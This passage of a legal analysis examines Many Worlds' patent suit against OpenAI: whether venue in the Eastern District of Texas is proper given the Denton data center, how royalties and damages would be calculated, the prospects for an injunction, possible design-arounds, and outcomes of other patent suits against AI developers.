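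The Denton campus is clearly a physical place, and long-term computing contracts suggest that OpenAI uses it regularly. It is harder for Many Worlds to show that the campus counts as OpenAI's own place of business. A lease or similar control can be enough, even without ownership.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI OpCo, a public contract signed in May 2025, lets OpenAI reserve the "exclusive use" of a specified amount and type of computing. CoreWeave can't change certain technical specifications without OpenAI's consent. These terms give some support to Many Worlds' allegation of dedicated capacity. But CoreWeave owns the equipment and must supply the staff, and a right to computing power isn't necessarily a right to occupy a building.

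The May agreement may not govern Denton. A loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha mentions another master agreement between the two companies, from March 2025. Under the May agreement, separate order forms specify the computing OpenAI buys, and their terms are confidential. Many Worlds will want to see the forms for Denton because they could give OpenAI more control than the general terms do.

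### Does anyone do OpenAI's business there?

*In re Google* (2020) is an even bigger obstacle for Many Worlds. Google had placed its own servers in internet providers' buildings in Tyler, Sherman and Texarkana to deliver popular content quickly to people nearby. *On the AI Edge of § 1400(b)* (Okano and Li, 2026) traces how judges within the Eastern District disagreed about these servers. A judge in Beaumont decided that they weren't a place of business, but the Marshall court decided in *SEVEN Networks v. Google* (2018) that they were, because Google controlled both the machines and the space they occupied. Within five months, patent owners had brought 34 suits against Google on the same theory.

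The Federal Circuit then ruled for Google in another case from Marshall. It agreed that a rented shelf can be a "place", but held that a place of business needs an employee or agent of the defendant who regularly conducts the defendant's business there. Google had no employees in the district. The internet providers installed its servers, connected them to their own networks, and did simple maintenance when Google asked, such as tightening screws. Installation happened only once per server, and the court considered maintenance "ancillary" to Google's actual business, which it described as producing, storing and furnishing what Google offers its customers.

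Even the Marshall court's earlier reasoning poses a problem for Many Worlds. In *SEVEN Networks*, the court stressed that Google had installed its own servers, and contrasted this with a "mere lease of digital space or computing power". OpenAI can argue that it has only such a lease in Denton.

| Company and place | Owner of the machines | Work done on site | Was venue proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
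| Google, East Texas (2020) | Google | Internet providers installed and maintained servers | No |
| Netflix, East Texas (2021) | Internet providers | Providers did continuing work for Netflix | Yes, according to a magistrate judge |
| Audible, Virginia (2025) | Amazon Web Services | Amazon staff installed and maintained servers | No |
| OpenAI, Denton | CoreWeave, apparently | Presumably maintenance by CoreWeave or its contractors | Not yet decided |

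Audible's case is the closest to OpenAI's. Audible sells audiobooks and used Amazon Web Services' data center in Ashburn, Virginia. Baker Botts' *AWS Servers Alone Won’t Establish Patent Venue in Virginia, Court Rules* reports that the judge dismissed the claims against Audible because the staff there at most installed, operated and maintained servers, and didn't distribute audiobooks. The Eastern District of Texas reached a similar result in *Mobility Workx v. Amazon* in August 2025, where the plaintiff relied partly on a server rack in a third party's building in Carrollton. According to Okano and Li, the court held that a server isn't enough for venue without the regular presence of an employee or agent doing the defendant's business.

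Many Worlds' best precedent is the Netflix decision. Netflix had transferred ownership of its video-delivery machines to internet providers but still monitored the machines, controlled their repairs and upgrades, and could erase their software remotely. According to Mintz's *Custom Servers Pin Netflix In the Eastern District of Texas* (2021), a magistrate judge in the Eastern District found that Netflix's control made the machines its place of business, and that the providers' continuing work made them its agents. Many Worlds could try to show that OpenAI supervises CoreWeave just as closely.

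Many Worlds can also argue that Denton is more central to OpenAI's business than a few storage servers were to Google's. If the chips there generate ChatGPT's answers, the people who keep them running are arguably helping to produce what OpenAI sells. CoreWeave (2025) said when it announced the first contract that it would provide capacity for both training OpenAI's models and delivering its services. Okano and Li leave open whether companies that run large AI models will need so much control over data centers that the operators become their agents.

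OpenAI would answer that replacing a failed chip is maintenance, regardless of what the chip computes. The May 2025 agreement also generally bars CoreWeave from accessing the data OpenAI processes on its machines, and states that neither company is the other's agent. A court isn't bound by that statement, because agency depends largely on whether one party has the right to direct the other's work. But OpenAI can point out that a customer who insists on certain equipment and reliable service isn't directing the technicians' work.

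Many Worlds might even argue that the agent need not be human, since the Federal Circuit declined to decide in *In re Google* whether a machine could be an agent. The argument would suit a case against an AI company, but it would be risky, because the requirement of an employee or agent would exclude very little if any automated server could count.

Many Worlds' reported allegations could all be true without OpenAI having an employee or agent in Denton, so IPWatchdog seems too generous in writing that they should, "if true", make the Eastern District a proper venue. IPWatchdog may have left out an allegation about people, and the judge could allow some discovery on the point. Many Worlds would have a much better argument for venue if OpenAI's own engineers regularly worked at the campus, or if OpenAI could tell CoreWeave's technicians what to do from day to day. Without such evidence, OpenAI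 is more likely than not to win the venue dispute. The better-known data-center campus built for OpenAI in Abilene can't help Many Worlds, because Abilene is in the Northern District of Texas.

### What happens if venue is improper

OpenAI must object to venue in its first response to the complaint, or it loses the right to object. If the objection succeeds, the judge can dismiss the case or transfer it to a district where Many Worlds could have sued. The most likely districts are Delaware, where OpenAI OpCo was formed, and the Northern District of California, where it has its headquarters. Many Worlds might prefer Delaware, where the Flinn suits are pending.

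MITII's failed patent suit against OpenAI seems to have moved in this way. Ex Parte's case summary, *Mitii Inc v. Openai Global LLC*, indicates that MITII was suing in the Central District of California in November 2025 and based venue partly on OpenAI's sales there, which aren't enough by themselves. The case then received a docket number in the Northern District, where a judge dismissed it.

A transfer could affect the outcome, because judges in Delaware and Northern California have historically been more willing than those in East Texas to find software patents ineligible on an early motion, and ineligibility may be OpenAI's best defense. The same patent law would apply in any of these courts, since the Federal Circuit hears the appeals either way.

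OpenAI also has to consider future lawsuits when it decides whether to fight over venue. If a judge rules that Denton is its place of business, other patent owners can sue it in Marshall on the same basis, as they did with Google. OpenAI wouldn't have to wait for a final judgment to challenge such a ruling. Cray and Google both won by asking the Federal Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court before the case ends.

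### Moving the case for convenience

Even if venue is proper, OpenAI can ask for a transfer by arguing that another court would be more convenient. The judge would consider factors such as where the witnesses and documents are, whether each court can compel reluctant witnesses to attend, how crowded each court is, and which community has a stake in the dispute.

In 2022, a few months after the magistrate judge's decision on venue, the Federal Circuit ordered Netflix's case moved to Northern California for convenience. But the Fifth Circuit, whose law governs these transfers in Texas, has since made them harder to get. *In re Clarke* (2024) required the party seeking a transfer to show clearly that the gain in convenience would be significant.

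OpenAI can argue that the engineers who built ChatGPT's search and memory features mostly work in San Francisco. Many Worlds can reply that lawyers inspect source code electronically, and that the inventors' company, ManyWorlds, Inc., was based in Texas. The inventors may be important witnesses on what they had developed by 2011. Finnegan's managing partner, James Barney, doubts that companies with a substantial presence in the district can persuade its judges to move cases elsewhere. Whether OpenAI has such a presence depends, again, on Denton.

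The decision is largely up to the judge. In a 2025 ruling published by FindLaw, a judge in Fort Worth kept a suit against Apple and OpenAI despite finding "at best minimal connections" to that part of Texas. That case fell under the looser general venue rule, and neither company had asked for a transfer.

OpenAI could also ask to move the case to another division of the Eastern District. Many Worlds filed in the Marshall Division, but Denton County is in the Sherman Division, on the other side of the district. Venue depends on the district, so a place of business in Denton would permit a suit in Marshall. But in *In re Radmax* (2013), the Fifth Circuit ordered a case moved from Marshall to Tyler because it had no real connection with Marshall. A judge could send this case to Sherman for the same reason.

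## What Many Worlds could recover, and how similar suits have ended

If Many Worlds wins, it will probably collect a royalty rather than force OpenAI to shut anything down. The amount depends mostly on how much of OpenAI's revenue a jury credits to the patented features. Under plausible assumptions, it could range from less than a million dollars to hundreds of millions.

### The reasonable royalty

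A patent owner who proves infringement is entitled to at least a reasonable royalty. To set one, the jury imagines the license that the owner and the infringer would have negotiated just before the infringement began. It assumes that both sides wanted a deal and knew the patent was valid and infringed.

OpenAI was already selling file search and adjustable text generation when the '603 and '388 patents issued, so the hypothetical negotiation over them would take place in May 2025. ManyWorlds, Inc., which apparently still owned the patents, would be the licensor. The royalty would depend more on what OpenAI expected at that time to earn from the features than on what it earned later.

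Earlier licenses to the same patents are usually the best evidence of a fair price, but the Federal Circuit's decision in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) shows how easily an expert can misuse them. A jury had awarded EcoFactor $20,019,300 for Google's infringement of a smart-thermostat patent. EcoFactor's damages expert relied on settlements with three other companies, each of which had paid a lump sum. He testified that all three had agreed to a specific rate per thermostat, which is redacted as "$X" in the public version of the court's opinion.

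The rate appeared in each contract only in an introductory clause describing what EcoFactor believed was reasonable. Two of the contracts also stated that the payment was not based on sales or a royalty. EcoFactor's chief executive testified that the lump sums came from multiplying sales by the rate, but nobody at EcoFactor had seen the other companies' sales figures. The court held, by eight votes to two, that the trial judge should have excluded the expert's testimony about the rate. It ordered a new trial on damages and left the finding of infringement in place.

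Lawyers disagree about how broadly the decision applies. Crouch (2025) calls it "a significant tightening" of the standard for damages experts. Proskauer's *EcoFactor v. Google* describes the holding as fairly narrow because it depended on the wording of three contracts. Judge Leonard Stark, who dissented in part, also thought it narrow but warned that people would misread it as a general restriction on experts. EcoFactor (2025) objected in its Supreme Court petition that the Federal Circuit had decided the appeal on a question of contract interpretation that neither side had briefed.

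Even under the narrow reading, Many Worlds can't create a market rate by settling with another AI company for a lump sum and writing its preferred figure into the contract. The clause would still be evidence of what Many Worlds was willing to accept, which could help OpenAI if the figure is low. The inventors' earlier patent sales, including the one to Uber, are a weak guide because they involved different patents and transferred ownership.

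### Apportionment, with a worked example

A patent on a bicycle's gear shifter doesn't entitle its owner to a percentage of the price of the whole bicycle, unless the shifter is the reason people buy the bicycle. In *Garretson v. Clark* (1884), a case about an improved mop head, the Supreme Court required the patent owner to separate the value of the improvement from that of the rest of the mop. Lawyers call this apportionment. Google also raised apportionment in *EcoFactor*, but the Federal Circuit declined to consider it at the rehearing.

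In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

royalty = accused US revenue × the feature's share of that revenue × royalty rate

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of OpenAI's liability.

| Hypothetical | Accused US revenue | Feature's share | Rate | Royalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 billion | 5% | 1% | $5 million |
| More revenue | $30 billion | 5% | 1% | $15 million |
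| More important feature | $10 billion | 20% | 1% | $20 million |
| Higher rate | $10 billion | 5% | 5% | $25 million |
| All three higher | $30 billion | 20% | 5% | $300 million |
| Minor feature, low rate | $10 billion | 1% | 0.5% | $500,000 |

Doubling any one input doubles the result. Revenue is the easiest of the three to establish because OpenAI keeps accounts, although the parties could still argue about foreign customers whose requests run on American servers. The feature's share is much more open to dispute. Many Worlds would look for evidence that people subscribe to ChatGPT for its memory and search, while OpenAI would say that they subscribe mainly for the language model. Without apportionment, the $5 million would become $100 million.

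For the '603 patent, OpenAI has an unusually good argument for a small royalty base, because it charges developers separately for file search. Its 2025 price was $2.50 per thousand searches, plus a fee for storage. At that price, a billion searches would bring in $2.5 million, and a 1% royalty would be $25,000. Many Worlds would answer that developers also pay for the tokens the model reads and writes, and that some of them wouldn't use the model at all if it couldn't search their files.

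Damages for a method claim also generally cover only actual uses of the method. For the '388 patent, that might mean counting only requests that combined retrieval with a temperature chosen by the developer.

### Which years count

A patent owner can't collect damages for infringement more than six years before it sued. For Many Worlds the cutoff is August 31, 2020, which is earlier than the launch of every product in the '742 count:

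| Product | First available |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 |
| Retrieval tool for developers | November 2023 |
| ChatGPT Memory | February 2024, as a limited test |
| Vector Stores and File Search | April 2024 |
| ChatGPT Search | October 2024 |
| ChatGPT Projects | December 2024 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | February 2025 |
| ChatGPT Shopping Research | November 2025 |

The limit might slightly reduce damages for the '202 patent. OpenAI opened its text-generation API to some developers in June 2020, the same month the patent issued, so Many Worlds would lose about two months of any damages for that service.

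The issue dates of the newer patents limit damages much more. Damages can start on May 13, 2025 for the '603 patent and May 20 for the '388 patent, a little over 15 months before the suit. The law allows a royalty for the period between an application's publication and the patent's issue, but only if the infringer actually knew of the published application and the patent's claims stayed substantially the same as the application's. Both applications became public in October 2024, and IPWatchdog mentions no allegation that OpenAI knew of them.

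ManyWorlds, Inc.'s old Synxi software could also reduce Many Worlds' damages. A patent owner that sells a patented product must mark it with the patent's number, or it can't recover damages for the time before it notified the infringer. In *Arctic Cat v. Bombardier* (2020), the Federal Circuit held that this rule still applies after the owner stops selling the unmarked product. If Synxi used the system patented in the '742 patent, and ManyWorlds, Inc. sold it unmarked after that patent issued in March 2014, Many Worlds might recover nothing under the patent for the years before it sued. The rule doesn't apply to patents that contain only method claims.

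All five patents probably expire in 2031 or 2032, since their 20-year terms run from the ordinary applications that followed the 2011 provisionals.

| Patent | Earliest possible damages | Expected expiry |
|---|---|---|
| '742 | Launch of an accused product | October 2031 |
| '433 | Launch of an accused product | 2031 or 2032 |
| '202 | August 31, 2020 | 2031 or 2032, or as late as August 2036 if it cites no earlier ordinary application |
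| '603 | May 13, 2025 | Probably October 2031 |
| '388 | May 20, 2025 | Probably October 2031 |

The Patent Office sometimes extends a patent's term to make up for its own delays, and a terminal disclaimer can shorten it. Owners also have to pay periodic fees to keep a patent in force. The last fee for the '742 patent was due in September 2025, and if nobody paid it by the end of the six-month grace period, the patent expired in March 2026. Many Worlds could still sue over infringement that occurred before then.

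### What OpenAI knew, and when

What OpenAI knew about the patents matters for induced infringement and enhanced damages, but not for direct infringement.

Deliberate ignorance can substitute for the knowledge that inducement requires. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that this willful blindness was enough.

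In *Commil v. Cisco* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere belief that a patent is invalid doesn't excuse inducing others to infringe it. A sincere belief that the customers don't infringe is still a defense. OpenAI's eligibility defense is strong, but because it concerns the patent's validity, it would defeat an inducement claim only if it succeeded. OpenAI's argument that a theme doesn't derive from a stored vector concerns infringement, so it could help even if it failed, provided OpenAI sincerely believed it.

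A judge can raise damages to as much as three times the jury's figure, so the $5 million in the example could become $15 million. Until *Halo v. Pulse* (2016), infringers could avoid this by presenting a reasonable defense at trial, even one their lawyers thought of years after the infringement began. Courts now look at what the company knew when it acted, and the patent owner only has to show that willfulness is more likely than not. The Supreme Court still meant enhanced damages for egregious conduct, so a judge can refuse them even after a jury finds willful infringement.

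IPWatchdog reports that Many Worlds alleges willful infringement, but mentions no letter, meeting or license offer through which OpenAI would have learned of the patents. MITII's complaint had a similar weakness. According to Ex Parte, it asked for a finding of willfulness without alleging any facts about what OpenAI knew before the suit. Evidence that OpenAI knew of the ManyWorlds patents could still emerge in discovery, for instance if a patent examiner had cited one of them against OpenAI's own applications.

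Without such evidence, OpenAI's knowledge of the patents began with the lawsuit. Judges in the Eastern District have generally allowed plaintiffs to pursue willfulness for conduct after the complaint. Judge Colm Connolly in Delaware held in *ZapFraud v. Barracuda* (2021) that a plaintiff can't use a complaint to establish the knowledge its own claims require. A transfer to Delaware could therefore remove enhanced damages from the case, at least before some judges there.

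Damages could start on different dates for the two newer patents. OpenAI seems to perform every step of the reported '603 method itself, so it could owe damages from May 2025. If developers, rather than OpenAI, directly infringe the '388 patent when they set a temperature, Many Worlds would have to prove that OpenAI induced them to infringe, and damages might not start until August 31, 2026.

### Could a judge order OpenAI to stop?

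Courts once granted injunctions almost automatically to patent owners who won. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court required an owner to show four things:

1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money can't adequately compensate for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favors an injunction.
4. An injunction wouldn't harm the public interest.

MercExchange owned a patent on online sales and had been willing to license it. The Court rejected the trial judge's view that this alone ruled out an injunction. It said that university researchers and self-made inventors, for example, might prefer to license their patents and still deserve an injunction. But an owner with no product loses no customers to the infringer, which makes the first two factors hard to meet. In Christopher Seaman's 2016 study of disputed requests, courts granted permanent injunctions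 to 16% of patent-assertion entities and 80% of other owners.

Many Worlds also weakens its case for an injunction by asking for continuing royalties, which implies that money would be adequate. The remaining factors don't help it much. A great many people use ChatGPT, and a judge would hesitate to disrupt it over a feature that may account for a small part of its value. Justice Anthony Kennedy similarly wrote in his *eBay* concurrence that damages may be enough when the patent covers a small component and the owner is using the threat of an injunction as leverage.

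The federal government has been arguing for a more generous approach to injunctions. In a June 2025 statement in *Radian Memory Systems v. Samsung*, another Eastern District case, the Justice Department and the Patent Office argued that a patent owner that doesn't make products can suffer irreparable harm, partly because a patent's value is often hard to calculate. Further government filings on injunctions followed into 2026.

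Many Worlds could use this argument, and the worked example supports it, since small changes in the assumptions change the royalty by a factor of hundreds. But courts estimate royalties despite similar difficulty in almost every patent case. If that difficulty were enough to justify an injunction, the *eBay* test would rule out very few patent owners. The government's statements don't bind judges, so an injunction against OpenAI remains unlikely. A judge who refused one would probably set a royalty for future use, which can be higher than the rate for past use because OpenAI would then be infringing knowingly.

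### Could OpenAI design around the patents?

OpenAI can stop owing royalties by changing its products so that they no longer meet at least one limitation of each claim, though it would still owe for any past infringement. The cost of that change also affects the imaginary negotiation, because a company that can avoid a patent for $1 million has little reason to pay $20 million for a license. Courts don't treat the cost of the cheaper alternative as a strict cap on the royalty, however.

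The '388 patent looks the easiest to avoid. OpenAI already refuses temperature settings on some of its models, and it could refuse them on the others whenever a request uses File Search. Developers would lose a little control, but most could still use the prompt to ask for more or less varied answers.

OpenAI could replace cosine similarity in the '603 method with the straight-line distance between vectors, but this may not help it much. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity, so both measures rank chunks in the same order. In the earlier example, documents A, C and B had similarities of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, and their squared distances from the query are 0.08, 0.40 and 0.80. Many Worlds would therefore have a strong argument that the substitute is equivalent, unless the applicant added cosine similarity to get the claim granted.

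To make a real change, OpenAI would have to search without comparing neural embeddings. It could use keywords alone, let the model search the files itself by trying different words and reading the results, or put short files directly into the prompt. These methods work well for some jobs, but keywords can miss relevant passages, and giving the model more text costs more.

OpenAI could avoid the '742 and '433 patents by keeping memory out of retrieval, so that past chats never influence which passages the system finds or how it uses them. That would probably work for ChatGPT Projects. It would hurt Shopping Research more, because that feature is useful largely because it learns what a shopper likes. The '202 patent may require no change to ordinary conversation, where OpenAI can already argue that no syntactical rules apply. OpenAI's safest step would be to keep personal information out of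 features that enforce a grammar, but it can't easily stop developers from adding that information.

### What happened in other suits against AI developers

OpenAI's clearest recent success is the case brought by MITII. According to Ex Parte, an occupational therapist had developed MITII's technology to help children with autism engage with messages. The four patents cover turning a text message into a short film in which a character speaks it. MITII claimed that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, infringed them. MITII had to argue that describing a person in a prompt amounts to "selecting a well-known animation character", although the patents illustrate that selection with a menu that includes Clint Eastwood.

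MITII first sued OpenAI on October 9, 2025, according to the docket on GreyB. After both sides agreed to move the case to Northern California, the court there dismissed it "with prejudice" on May 8, 2026, which means MITII can't bring the same claims again.

In MITII's suit against OpenAI, the court found the patents ineligible, as Bloomberg Law reported, although PatSnap's *MITII v. OpenAI*, which reproduces the judgment, describes the grounds as undisclosed and the patents as still enforceable against other companies. Since *Blonder-Tongue v. University of Illinois* (1971), an owner that has had a fair chance to defend a claim and lost on validity generally can't assert it against anyone else. MITII will therefore have trouble asserting the rejected claims unless it overturns the ruling on appeal.

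The court never had to decide what "selecting" meant, so the case is little help in predicting how judges will apply old claim language to new AI products. It is a better guide to eligibility, mainly for the '433 and '202 patents, which also concern adapting information for a person. It is less helpful for vector search, which is more technical than a talking cartoon.

Two other 2026 rulings from the same district show how much the details of a patent's claims matter. In May, a judge dismissed most of Orion Labs Tech's case against Talkdesk over assistants and bots in group conversations but, as Bloomberg Law reported, found that one patent's representative claim was not directed to the abstract idea of translation. Fuga (2026), in *N.D. California*, describes a ruling entirely in favor of Sanas.AI, which had sued Krisp over five patents on accent translation and speech processing. Chief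 Judge Richard Seeborg found that the claims described concrete technical methods and refused to end the case early. Many Worlds will want to show that its '388 patent does the same.

The University of Tennessee's suit against Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. Reuters' *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* (2026) reports that the university's research foundation filed it in Delaware on July 20, 2026, over two patents on neuroscience-inspired computing. Like Many Worlds, the foundation wants damages and an injunction. It may have a better chance of getting the injunction because of what the Supreme Court wrote about university researchers, but it would still have to explain why damages alone wouldn't be enough.

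Reuters adds that the case is "thought to be the first" patent suit against Anthropic, but GreyB lists an earlier one, *Yonce v. Openai, LP*. Haden Christian Yonce, acting without a lawyer, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI in Delaware on October 9, 2025, and asked for a temporary restraining order the same day. The listing shows no ruling on that request and no later activity. We can infer very little about Many Worlds' prospects from a case like this, because people who represent themselves seldom get far in patent litigation, whatever the merits of their inventions.

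These cases are too few to give a success rate. Most patent suits settle, usually on confidential terms, before a court rules on the merits. In a 2014 study of suits filed in 2008 and 2009, John Allison, Mark Lemley and David Schwartz found that patent owners won only 26% of those that reached a definitive merits ruling. That was before *Alice*, which made software patents easier to defeat. The 50% success rate for patent owners before Eastern District juries is higher because it excludes every case that a judge ended before trial.

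A jury verdict may not bring quick payment either. EcoFactor sued Google in January 2020 and won at trial, but in May 2025 it was still waiting for a second jury to decide what Google owed. A similar delay would take Many Worlds to about the end of 2031, by which time most or all of its patents will probably have expired. It could still collect damages for infringement that occurred before they expired, but it could no longer threaten an injunction, so it would have much less leverage in settlement talks.
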